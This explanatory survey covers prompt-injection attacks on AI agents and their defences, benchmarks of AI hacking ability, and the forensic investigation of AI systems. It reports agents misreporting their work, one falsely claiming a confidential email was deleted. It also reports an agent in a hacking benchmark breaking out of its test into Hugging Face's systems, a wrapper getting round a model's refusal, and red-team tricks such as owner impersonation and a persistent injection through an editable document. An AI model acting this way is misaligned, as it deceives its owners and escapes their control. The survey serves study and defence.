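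3. The model calls the mail tool with the second address. A tool filter makes the model choose its tools before it reads any mail. It would have removed the mail tool if the manager had asked only for a summary, but this manager also wants replies. A second model could still check the call before it runs, as in *StepGuard* (2026), or the assistant could ask the manager to confirm it.
4. Ordinary code sends the menu. A rule in that code could block the message because the address came from an email and not from the manager.

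Defences at the last two steps can work even after the injection has fooled the model.

### Measuring usefulness and security together

AgentDojo is the best-known test of this kind. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built it at ETH Zurich with the company Invariant Labs. The first version simulates four settings: an office with email and calendars, a Slack chat workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It pairs every user task in a setting with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives

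40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases.

By June 2026 there were more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts, for example to see whether money has moved. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might also fool the judge.

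AgentDojo reports how often an agent completes the user's task when nobody attacks it, how often it still does so under attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal.

Attack success alone would be misleading, since an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score. In the 2024 tests, weaker models were often harder to attack because they could not carry out the attacker's instructions either. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), injections aimed at agents doing legal work succeeded less often against OSS-120B (30.9%) than against GPT-5.4 (58.1%), because OSS-120B could not handle enough text and missed some of the injections.

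When AgentDojo came out, no model completed more than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. The most effective version of the researchers' standard attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o. The attack succeeded in 92% of cases in the Slack setting, where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read.

Newer models do much better. The table below combines results from AgentDojo and two newer tests, *INFUSE* (2026) and AgentDyn. *INFUSE* covers 40 tasks. *StepGuard* describes AgentDyn as having longer tasks in which the agent must change its plan as it goes and some third-party instructions are helpful. The DeepSeek result comes from *AutoDojo* (2026) and the GPT-5.6 Sol results from *Climbing the Hill* (2026). The tests and attacks differ, so the results cannot be used to rank the models.

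| Model and test | Attack success | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentDojo | Below 10% | 89.5% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, INFUSE | 8.4% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, INFUSE | 33.8% | 77.5% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AgentDyn (GitHub tasks) | 7.9% in one attempt, 16.7% in ten | – | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AgentDyn (daily-life tasks) | 0.3% in one attempt, 2.5% in ten | – | 73.8% |

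Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted far more attacks than GPT-4o mini but completed fewer tasks under attack, so an attacker who only wanted to stop the work would have done better against Haiku. A test therefore needs to measure both resistance to attacks and task completion under attack.

The low figures for GPT-5.6 Sol probably understate the risk, because the attacking language model was trained against GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model in the same family. The researchers could not afford to train it against Sol. Training against Terra raised the attacker's success rate over ten attempts from 6.1% to 45.0%.

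Persistence helps human attackers too. In a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 0.6% of conversations when the agent used ordinary tools. But as people kept trying, successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate against every model tested.

The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. A request such as "reply to the routine ones" leaves the agent a lot to decide. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the request left the most for the agent to decide, and 13.9% when it left the least.

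### Two weeks with live agents

Benchmarks test situations planned in advance, whereas *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) let twenty AI researchers improvise. Over two weeks in February 2026, they tried to break a group of agents running in a live laboratory. Northeastern University led the study, with co-authors at Harvard, MIT, the University of British Columbia and elsewhere, and several independent researchers.

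The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects a model to messaging apps and to the computer it runs on. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a Discord chat server. The agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own standing instructions. OpenClaw keeps those instructions and a daily log in files on disk that can later serve as evidence.

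The team describes eleven cases of failure. Many began with a plausible request from somebody who had no authority over the agent. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and got someone else's agent to provide a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine of them. Another agent refused to give out a social security number from an email, but provided the whole email, including the number, when asked for the email itself.

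A researcher tried to impersonate an agent's owner by taking the owner's display name. This failed in an existing channel, where the agent detected that the account's permanent ID did not match. It worked in a new private channel, where the agent accepted the name, deleted its own memory files and handed over administrator access.

The most elaborate attack was a prompt injection that lasted across conversations. A researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added rules that led the agent to remove people from the server and try to get other agents to shut down.

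The agents also misreported their own work. One had no tool for deleting a confidential email, so it reset its mail program and said the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox.

Cruder attacks failed. Agents recognised instructions hidden in encoded text and in images, rejected more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands, and refused to forge the sender of an email.

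The study gives no failure rates, and estimating them was not its aim. A single case proves that a failure can happen, and improvisation can find cases that a fixed test would miss. For example, several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before someone found a way that worked.

But the cases cannot show how often an ordinary user would meet these failures, because the team did not record every unsuccessful attempt. They also cannot show whether Kimi or Claude was safer, because different people tried different tricks on each model.

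The set-up was also riskier than OpenClaw's developers advise. In the online version of the study, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that OpenClaw is not meant for several users at once, and that its security guidance warns against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's channels. The agents had more freedom to run commands than the default settings allow. Some of the failures may therefore be due more to this configuration than to weaknesses in agents generally. However, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw as highly representative of current agents, partly because companies often copy or adapt open-source projects like it.

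### What the defences cost

Developers can train a model to ignore injected text, or they can assume that some injections will fool it and limit what the agent may do. Training leaves the agent with all its tools and lets it change its plans as it reads. But training doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore every injection, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that trained models remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the defence.

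Outsiders cannot easily measure how much this training reduces a commercial model's usefulness, because they would need to compare the same model with and without it. Debenedetti and colleagues discussed such training but tested only defences added around GPT-4o. Claude Haiku 4.5's loss of 22.4 percentage points under attack could be partly due to this training, if the model abandons legitimate work when it encounters suspicious text, but the totals alone do not show whether that happened.

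Limiting what the agent can do gives stronger protection against some attacks. The simple tool filter cut attack success on GPT-4o to 7.5% in the 2024 tests, mostly because many user tasks involved only reading, while the attacker needed to send or change something. In 17% of cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. The filter also fails when the tools needed depend on what the agent reads during the task.

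CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others published in 2025, sets finer limits. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted material but cannot call any tools. Ordinary code tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a set of rules before every tool call. In the lunch test, a rule could let the assistant reply to the tester but stop it from sending the menu to the second address. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while the agent's task performance remained comparable.

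AgentDojo may make this design look better than it is, because many of its tasks can be planned in advance. If the manager writes, "Please do what Anna asks in her email," an assistant that sticks to a plan made before opening the email cannot do this, and neither can a model trained to ignore every instruction in a message. AgentDyn tests for this problem by including helpful instructions from third parties.

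Detectors change neither the model nor its permissions, but they can prevent tasks from being completed when they flag ordinary text as an attack. In *AutoDojo*, a detector called PIGuard cut the success rate of a fixed attack on DeepSeek V4 Pro to zero, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that *AutoDojo* generated still succeeded against PIGuard in 8.2% of cases, more often than the fixed attack had with no detector.

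Several of the defences that Debenedetti and colleagues tried made GPT-4o complete more tasks when nobody was attacking, probably because they drew the model's attention back to the user's request. Repeating the request after each tool call was one of the better defences, but the researchers doubted that it would work against an attacker who knew about it and told the model to ignore later instructions.

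Limits on tools do not help when the attacker only wants to change what the agent tells its user. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing whose hidden text makes a travel agent always recommend that hotel. An email that caused the manager's assistant to leave a complaint out of its summary would also pass every check on tools and addresses.

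## How do labs measure what AI adds to an attacker's abilities?

An AI system can be an attacker's tool as well as the target. Labs that study it as a tool can measure capability, uplift or observed misuse. Capability is what a model can do in a test. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than without it. Observed misuse is what attackers have done with AI outside the lab.

Capability, uplift and observed misuse each need a different kind of evidence. To show capability, a lab needs a task and a reliable way to check success. To show uplift, it has to compare people who have the model with similar people who do not. Evidence of observed misuse comes from sources such as malware samples, adverts on criminal markets and AI companies' account logs.

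A model's capability and the uplift it gives attackers are weak evidence of each other. A model that can break into a program has a capability, but it may give no uplift if free tools can already do the same. A model that fails every hacking test may still give a fraudster a lot of help with writing letters. University labs have concentrated on capability, which is the easiest to measure.

### Tests built from repaired vulnerabilities

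Early tests of hacking agents used puzzles from "capture the flag" contests, where competitors break into small programs written for the purpose. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a more realistic test built at UC Berkeley. It uses 1,507 real vulnerabilities (software faults that an attacker could exploit) from 188 open-source projects.

The Berkeley team took the vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs fuzzers on open-source programs. OSS-Fuzz stores an input that triggers each vulnerability and keeps checking whether the developers have repaired it. The team searched the code changes from the last day before OSS-Fuzz detected each repair and found the one that fixed the vulnerability. This gave them a copy of the program from just before the repair and another from just after. A language model then turned the developers' note on the repair into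 a description of the vulnerability, typically about 24 words long. The team dropped cases where the note was vague or covered several repairs.

An agent gets the description, the source code of the unrepaired copy (typically almost 400,000 lines) and a running version to experiment on. It has to write an input that triggers the vulnerability. The team built both copies with sanitizers, which are checks that stop a program when it does something unsafe, such as reading memory it should not touch. The agent succeeds if its input crashes the unrepaired copy but not the repaired one, so nobody has to judge the answer. The crash shows that the input triggers a vulnerability, and the lack of a crash in the repaired copy shows that it is the one the developers repaired.

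In one case, the description named a function that reads an image format and said that the function fails when one part of the file is too short. The agent found the function in the code, found a sample image and built a similar file. Nothing happened, so the agent added a byte, and the program crashed.

Agents' success in 2025 depended heavily on what information the team gave them. An agent using GPT-4.1 triggered only 3.5% of the vulnerabilities when it had the code but no description, and did much better when it also saw the repair. More reasoning also helped some models. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5's success rate rose from 7.7% with minimal reasoning to 22.0% with a lot of reasoning.

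The agents also found vulnerabilities they had not been asked to find. Some of their inputs crashed the repaired copies, and 35 of those inputs also crashed the newest versions of the programs. The team traced these crashes to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. It then ran agents on 431 projects without giving them any descriptions, and they found 25 more. This is stronger evidence of a useful capability than the scores, because there were no known answers for the models to remember.

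CyberGym covers only faults that sanitizers can detect, mostly memory errors in programs written in C and C++. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford with a co-author at Berkeley, includes other kinds of fault among its 40 vulnerabilities in 25 systems. Organisations had paid the people who reported the vulnerabilities between $10 and $30,485 each.

One of these vulnerabilities let any user of an online service delete another user's project, because the code never checked who owned it. The deletion does not crash the program, so a sanitizer would miss the problem. The Stanford team therefore wrote an exploit (a program that uses the vulnerability to do damage) for each vulnerability, along with a repair and a script that checks whether the damage has happened, which in this case means checking whether the project has been deleted.

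The team set three tasks for each vulnerability. To pass "Detect", an agent has to find a vulnerability by itself and write an exploit that works on the current version of the program but not on a repaired one. In "Exploit", the team tells the agent what the vulnerability is, and the agent has to cause the specified damage. In "Patch", it has to change the code so that the team's exploit fails while the program still passes its normal tests. The test covered only 40 vulnerabilities. With up to three attempts at each task, the best agents of 2025 passed five of the Detect tasks (12.5%), 27 of the Exploit tasks (67.5%) and 36 of the Patch tasks (90%).

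*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Illinois, lets an AI agent choose how to attack 40 web applications with critical vulnerabilities. The agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as taking the site offline, copying a secret table or logging in as the administrator. A grading program on the same server checks for all eight. The researchers spent 5 to 24 hours setting up and exploiting each vulnerability, which helps to explain why the test has only 40 tasks.

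### From a crash to a working attack

An attacker who can crash a program usually still has a lot of work to do before breaking in. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of that work AI models can do. Researchers at UC Berkeley, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, UC Santa Barbara and Arizona State University designed the test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design, gave access to their models and helped to run some of the experiments.

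The agent started with an input that triggered one of 898 vulnerabilities and had to turn it into an exploit that ran code without permission. The team hid a secret value where only such code could read it. A second agent then checked whether the first had used the assigned vulnerability or an easier one nearby.

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120, with common defences switched off and two hours per task. The researchers did not count another 69 cases for Mythos Preview and 90 for GPT-5.5 in which the model obtained the secret value by using a different vulnerability. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, including one that loads programs at unpredictable places in memory. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

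These figures describe what the models can do when a company removes its safety filters for approved researchers, which is more than ordinary customers can get from them. With OpenAI's default filters on, the service blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and the agent made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. The team did not try to get around the filters, though a determined attacker would.

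A run of ExploitGym later led to a real break-in. In July 2026, OpenAI was running its own models on the benchmark without their usual safeguards and with limited internet access. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), an agent trying to solve the benchmark exploited an unknown vulnerability in the software that supplied its downloads, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Labs that test for hacking ability therefore have to assume that the model may be able to break out of the test.

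### How far the scores have risen

ExploitBench, which the security firm Bugcrowd built with experts at Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in attacking the engine that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* reported that Mythos, with occasional human hints, reached the top stage on 21 of 41 vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.5 reached it on two. Bugcrowd's David Brumley warned against assuming the same results for other kinds of software, such as web applications.

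The table shows the best score at each benchmark's launch and the most recent high score.

| Benchmark | Task | Best score at launch | Recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a described vulnerability | 22.0% (2025) | 97% (TrendAI, August 2026) |
| CVE-Bench | Attack a web application | 13% (2025) | 90% (GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026) |
| ExploitGym | Run code without permission | 17.5% (May 2026) | 39.5% (GPT-5.5-Cyber, June 2026) |
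| ExploitBench | Take over Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21 of 41 (2026) | 100% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Companies reported all the recent scores for their own products. The ExploitGym figure comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*, and the ExploitBench figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also reported almost 26% on ExploitGym for GPT-5.5, about twice what the academic team had measured for the same model a month earlier. A different time limit or set of tools could explain the difference.

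The CVE-Bench score covers only 34 of the 40 tasks. *CyberEvolver* (2026) adds that the score comes from the first version of the test, and that later audits found problems with how that version measured success.

The top CyberGym score belongs to a product that combines seven models, built by TrendAI (2026), a business unit of the security company Trend Micro. TrendAI puts the best single models at about 84%. Conventional software produced about 30% of the product's successful inputs without a language model. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst argues that small differences between top scores mean little, since some of the remaining failures come from mismatches between a vulnerability's description and its repair. Models may also remember published vulnerabilities, although the Berkeley team found no clear sign of this in 2025.

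Newer tests are designed to stay difficult as models improve. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), also led from Berkeley, requires an agent to find a vulnerability, prove it and repair it without breaking the program. Agents were good at the repairs but struggled to find and prove vulnerabilities. Irregular, an AI security firm, tests models against real phones, databases and networks with their defences on and no planted vulnerabilities (Help Net Security, *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*, 2026). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found an unknown vulnerability in a widely used open-source database and wrote a working exploit for it.

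### Agents and professionals on the same network

Benchmarks give an agent a single program to attack, whereas a real network has thousands of machines, most of which are no use to an attacker. Organisations hire penetration testers to break into such networks and report how they did it. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI, had ten penetration testers and several AI agents attack a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines.

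The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. They also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which one model plans and assigns tasks to other models that work in parallel. They scored all participants on how difficult and serious their findings were.

One version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It submitted 11 findings, and nine (82%) were valid. Each professional made between 3 and 13 valid findings, and eight submitted no false ones. A second version of ARTEMIS, built on GPT-5 alone, also submitted 11 findings, but only 55% were valid.

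The paper's abstract compares ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60. In the $18 version, 55% of findings were valid. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, only $1 less than the professional.

The agents made mistakes that a person looking at a screen would not make. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had sent it back to the login page. Eight of the ten professionals took over a Windows machine through a graphical remote-control page, which ARTEMIS could not operate properly. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load it. ARTEMIS works from the command line, so it could skip the browser's security check.

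The researchers later gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. It apparently had the skill to exploit them but needed help locating them.

The study included only ten professionals, too few for firm statistical conclusions. It compared ten hours of work, while a normal penetration test lasts one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked, so the study does not show whether an agent could have gone unnoticed. The agents used models from mid-2025, so the results probably understate what current agents can do.

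### What an uplift trial would need

The Stanford-led study compared people working without an agent to agents working without people. Uplift concerns people working with AI. To measure it, a lab would assign volunteers at random to two groups, give only one of them the model, and compute

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it.

The group without the model should keep its search engines and hacking tools, because a real attacker would have them. The lab also has to decide whether to recruit beginners or experts, who may benefit in different ways. If everyone or no one can do the task, the study will show no uplift, however useful the model is.

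Trials that compare people working with and without a model need many participants. Suppose each group has 20 volunteers, and 10 succeed without the model and 14 with it. The measured uplift is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +50, so the model may have made no difference. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to between 11 and 29 points. Paying those 400 people the $2,000 that Lin and colleagues paid each professional would cost $800,000. By comparison, running a model through all of CyberGym in 2025 cost about $3,000.

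Developers and governments therefore often have to infer how much an AI system would help an attacker from what the system can do. This inference is most convincing when an agent does the whole job alone, since a beginner could then get the result by asking for it. It is weaker when the agent needs expert guidance, as ARTEMIS did to find the vulnerabilities it had missed.

### Misuse outside the lab

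AI companies can see what customers ask their models to do, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published reports on criminals and state-backed groups using their models. Universities rarely have access to logs of these requests, so they study what they can observe from outside the companies.

In *Malla* (2024), researchers at Indiana University studied the criminal market for chatbots. The title is their term for malicious services built on language models. Sellers seldom needed their own model. They put a simple interface on either a commercial model, which they used against its provider's rules, or an openly available one without safety training. They advertised the service on underground marketplaces and sold it through their own websites. Buyers could use it to generate malicious code, phishing emails and scam pages.

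The models in the study are now outdated, but it showed that people were selling such services. It could not show whether the buyers stole more than they would have without them. A period without major reported attacks is also hard to interpret. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the evidence on Mythos and described a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its release led to no catastrophe. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about smaller crimes, which victims may not notice or may never connect with AI.

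Evidence of misuse can also be misread. In August 2025, the security firm ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files and demands payment. The program was a prototype that New York University researchers had uploaded during testing to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files. ESET, which found it there, had seen no attacks and thought it might be a proof of concept, but many headlines treated it as the work of criminals.

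*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a ransomware prototype that has a language model write its malicious code during the attack. Ordinary ransomware carries this code with it, so antivirus programs can learn to recognise it, but the prototype's code can differ each time. In controlled tests, modest open-weight models could handle every stage from searching the victim's files to writing the ransom note. The researchers left out the means to spread to other machines, survive a restart or hide from advanced security software. They advise defenders to watch for unusual access to sensitive files and to restrict programs' connections to language models.

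Headlines reported the prototype as misuse, though it had demonstrated a capability. A file on VirusTotal proves that somebody wrote a program, but the program may never have been used on a victim. A clear label inside the file, or a warning to security firms before the upload, might have prevented the confusion.

### Should researchers publish attacks?

The NYU paper gave defenders advance warning of a new kind of attack, but it also showed criminals that the attack works with cheap models. Researchers who study attacks regularly face this conflict.

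Lin and colleagues published ARTEMIS in full because, they argue, defenders need good testing tools and the alternatives are expensive human testers or closed commercial products. They also say that regulators need evidence and that other scientists need to be able to repeat the work. In their view, one more tool adds little risk because similar ones already exist and are easy to build.

The last argument is the weakest. Every team can make it about earlier tools, so it gives nobody a reason to stop. It also fits poorly with the study's results, in which ARTEMIS did far better than the existing agents. Anthropic's Claude Code refused the task, while ARTEMIS got the same underlying model to carry it out. An attacker could benefit from both the better performance and the way around refusals.

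Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a benchmark's scoring for faults like those in the first version of CVE-Bench. Governments and companies might then rely on wrong figures.

Many teams, including the GRIEF fuzzer team, publish their measurements but withhold whatever would help an attacker most. Wang, Shi and colleagues used only vulnerabilities that developers had repaired at least three months earlier. For the new vulnerabilities they found, they promised to withhold the triggering inputs until a repair was available or 90 days had passed. Withholding details until a repair is available works less well when the discovery is a general method, as with the NYU prototype, because no single repair will make it harmless.

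University ethics boards mainly protect people who take part in research. Stanford's study needed approval because it recorded professionals at work. As further safeguards, a researcher watched every agent and could stop it at any time, and the university repaired all the vulnerabilities before publication. But if an agent attacks a copy of a program on the lab's own computer, the experiment has no human participants, so a board may have nothing to review, even if the result could harm thousands of people.

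Conferences fill some of this gap when they decide which papers to accept. USENIX Security, a leading conference in the field, requires authors to discuss the ethics of their work and expects them to share their code and data or explain why they cannot. By the time reviewers read a paper, however, the researchers have finished the experiment and may already have put the results online. The lab usually makes the most important decisions, such as whether to upload a working prototype to a public website.

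## How can an investigator reconstruct what an AI system did?

Here, "AI forensics" means the investigation of AI systems themselves. Many researchers also use the term for the use of AI in ordinary investigations, for example to sort the files on a seized computer. Baggili and Behzadan, then at the University of New Haven in the United States, proposed the investigation of AI systems as a separate field in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (2019). They defined it as the tools, techniques and protocols for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI systems. An investigator should be able to find out what led to a failure, whether somebody caused it deliberately, who is responsible and whether anyone could have prevented it.

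An investigator may have to defend the findings in court, so Baggili and Behzadan started from the Daubert guidelines, which US courts use to decide whether to admit expert evidence. A judge considers whether the method has been tested, what its error rate is, whether it has been published and peer reviewed, and whether the relevant scientists accept it. Error rates are a particular problem for a young field because measuring them requires trying a method on many cases with known answers.

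Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), from the universities of Augsburg and Bochum in Germany, object in *FALC* that the 2019 definition covers only failures. A fraudster's chat history can be evidence even if the chatbot worked perfectly. They list the artefacts (traces useful to an investigator) that each stage of an AI system's life can leave, from design documents and data purchases to billing records. They advise investigators to search every stage, no matter when the suspected crime took place.

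They conclude that investigators can obtain almost all of these artefacts with existing or slightly adapted techniques, because an AI system keeps its files in the same places as any other program. Interpreting the files is harder. Existing techniques can show which actions a system took, or whether somebody swapped the model during deployment, but the team found no adequate technique for working out a model's intended purpose from its files or determining whether it is a stolen copy of another model.

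### One incident, three investigators

An investigator cannot copy a file without access to the computer that holds it, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun built their process model around white-box, grey-box and black-box access. The model divides an investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting, and describes what an investigator can do in each phase at each level of access. They illustrate it with a hypothetical case.

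A financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's model. The assistant can read a retrieval store and clients' past conversations, and it can make transactions through a tool that policy checks are supposed to control. Over several weeks, it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes a transaction nobody authorised. Possible causes include a false document in the retrieval store, weak controls on the transaction tool and poisoned data used in fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a task). The firm, the model's provider and a regulator each investigate.

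The firm using the AI system can collect its prompts, logs, retrieval store, and records of tool calls and policy checks, but it does not have the model. The provider can collect the weights, fine-tuning data and training settings. The regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over. It has to ask the provider for anything more, and there is no standard procedure for such requests.

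**Preservation.** An investigator must be able to show later that nobody has altered the evidence. Investigators usually compute a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, and keep a chain of custody, a record of everyone who handled the evidence. This works well for the provider's weights and training data. The firm's retrieval store changes whenever somebody adds a document, so the firm freezes a copy, but the store may have been different during the fraud. The regulator can save only transcripts and the version name that the provider reported, and it then learns that the provider has since updated the model.

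In the analysis stage, the provider traces the bad advice to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. The firm finds that the suspicious document in its retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that the policy checks ran as configured. These findings weaken two explanations but do not identify the cause. The regulator builds a surrogate model that imitates the original and shows that the harmful advice was systematic, but cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or its input.

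The firm files the incident report, using the provider's findings as well as its own. It has high confidence that the data was poisoned, medium confidence in its account of what happened inside its own system and, because the model has changed, low confidence in its findings about the behaviour seen from outside.

In the example, the provider volunteers a finding that implicates its own training data. In a real case, a provider facing a lawsuit might withhold it, and neither the firm nor the regulator could check. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data give indications, not automatic proof, so the "high confidence" in their example may be too strong. If the policy checks ran as configured but still let an unauthorised transaction through, the firm may have configured them badly.

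The two researchers call their workflow a first scaffold and say that nobody has yet evaluated it on a collection of real investigations.

### Which evidence disappears first?

Investigators usually copy an ordinary computer's memory before its disks, because memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order of volatility for AI systems, starting with the evidence that disappears fastest.

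| | Evidence | Can an investigator recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory: the model's intermediate calculations on graphics processors or similar chips | Rarely, since the next request may overwrite it |
| 2 | Context window: the full text the model received, including standing instructions and fetched documents | Only if somebody logged or intercepted it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Only if somebody was recording at the time |
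| 4 | Main memory of the computer running the serving or agent software | In principle, but tools for reading it are immature |
| 5 | Serving logs | Yes, if logging was switched on |
| 6 | Retrieval store | Yes, but its contents keep changing |
| 7 | The agent's saved memory and records of its tool calls | Yes, if the agent software kept them |
| 8 | Weights, including copies saved during training | Easily, for whoever holds the model |
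| 9 | Training data and records of how the developer used it | Yes, but usually only the developer has them |

The evidence at the top of this list is usually gone before anybody notices a problem, unless the victim had arranged to record it. The evidence at the bottom lasts and is often the best evidence of poisoning, but it belongs to the developer rather than the victim. In the invented case, after weeks of fraud, the firm had only the prompts it had happened to log, and the data that explained the fraud was on the provider's computers.

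The order is a guide and may not suit every product. If a program deletes its logs every day, for instance, preserving them is more urgent than preserving a retrieval store that rarely changes.

The law can help investigators by requiring companies to keep records before anything goes wrong. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point to the European Union's AI Act. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, Article 12 requires automatic recording of events over the system's lifetime, in enough detail to reconstruct how it functioned. Article 19 covers retention of those logs, and Article 18 covers technical documentation. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. Under Article 26, a company that uses the system and identifies such an incident must inform the provider and the authorities. If the company cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duties.

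These rules should give a firm in the grey-box position more logs to examine, but they take effect in stages, so investigators cannot yet assume the logs exist. An office email assistant may also fall outside the high-risk category and keep no such logs.

### Proving which model was running

An outsider who examines a commercial model over the internet has no copy of it, and the provider can change or retire the model without notice. The outsider may therefore be unable to repeat the examination years later, as an expert with a copy of a hard disk can. The regulator in the example had a version name but could not verify that the model it examined was the one that gave the bad advice.

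Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify a missing safeguard that they call model version attestation. It would be a verifiable, timestamped link between a given behaviour and the exact model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving conditions that produced it. They leave its design to future research.

A provider could attach a digitally signed record to every answer, containing hashes of the weights, the settings and the documents the model had read. If the provider later produced a model for examination, an expert with access to its weights could hash them and compare the result with the record. The provider would have to create the record along with the answer and keep the old version of the model. A matching hash would identify the model, but it would not guarantee that the model would give the same answer again.

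### What an agent leaves on a computer

When an agent runs on its owner's computer, investigators can access much of the evidence. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) catalogues what OpenClaw, the open-source assistant also tested in *Agents of Chaos*, leaves on disk. Gruber works at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Hilgert at Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute.

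The researchers first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data. They then installed it on a virtual machine and made a disk image, an exact copy of the disk. After each action, such as setting up the agent or giving it a task, they made another image. They used software to compare each image with the one before and list every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed its name, contents or timestamps. They then filtered out the operating system's background activity, opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed.

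Nearly all the evidence was in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. The most useful files were the session transcripts, which contain the user's messages, the model's replies and every tool call with its exact arguments and result. An investigator could use them to check an agent's account of its own work, since *Agents of Chaos* reports that such accounts were sometimes false.

When a conversation is deleted, OpenClaw keeps the transcript but renames the file and adds the time of deletion. Backups of old settings show which permissions the agent had earlier. A separate folder records scheduled jobs, so an investigator can identify actions that no user had just requested.

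OpenClaw also writes logs that partly overlap with the transcripts. If a tool call appears in a log but not in the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript. But when OpenClaw starts up, it deletes logs more than 24 hours old, so an investigator who restarts it could destroy this evidence.

Gruber and Hilgert sort the artefacts into five classes:

- Reasoning: what the model wrote while deciding what to do.
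- Identity and configuration: the choice of model, the standing instructions and the permissions.
- Knowledge: notes from earlier conversations, details about the user and a search index.
- Communication: messages, attachments and the channels they came through.
- Actions: tool calls, scheduled jobs and tasks handed to other agents.

The researchers compared these classes with published findings on ChatGPT's mobile app and AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building groups of agents. All the findings fitted the classes, although the researchers did not examine either product themselves.

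An agent's written reasoning can help show why it acted, and ordinary software leaves no such record. But OpenClaw can save only what the model's provider sends, and the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini send summaries. Gruber and Hilgert also cite evidence that written reasoning often omits what influenced a model's answer. An investigator should therefore treat written reasoning as a claim and check it against the tool calls.

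The transcript can also contain reasoning and tool results that the user never saw on screen. This matters when assigning blame, because an owner who asked for a summary may not have known that the agent was also sending files.

### Why the same request can leave different traces

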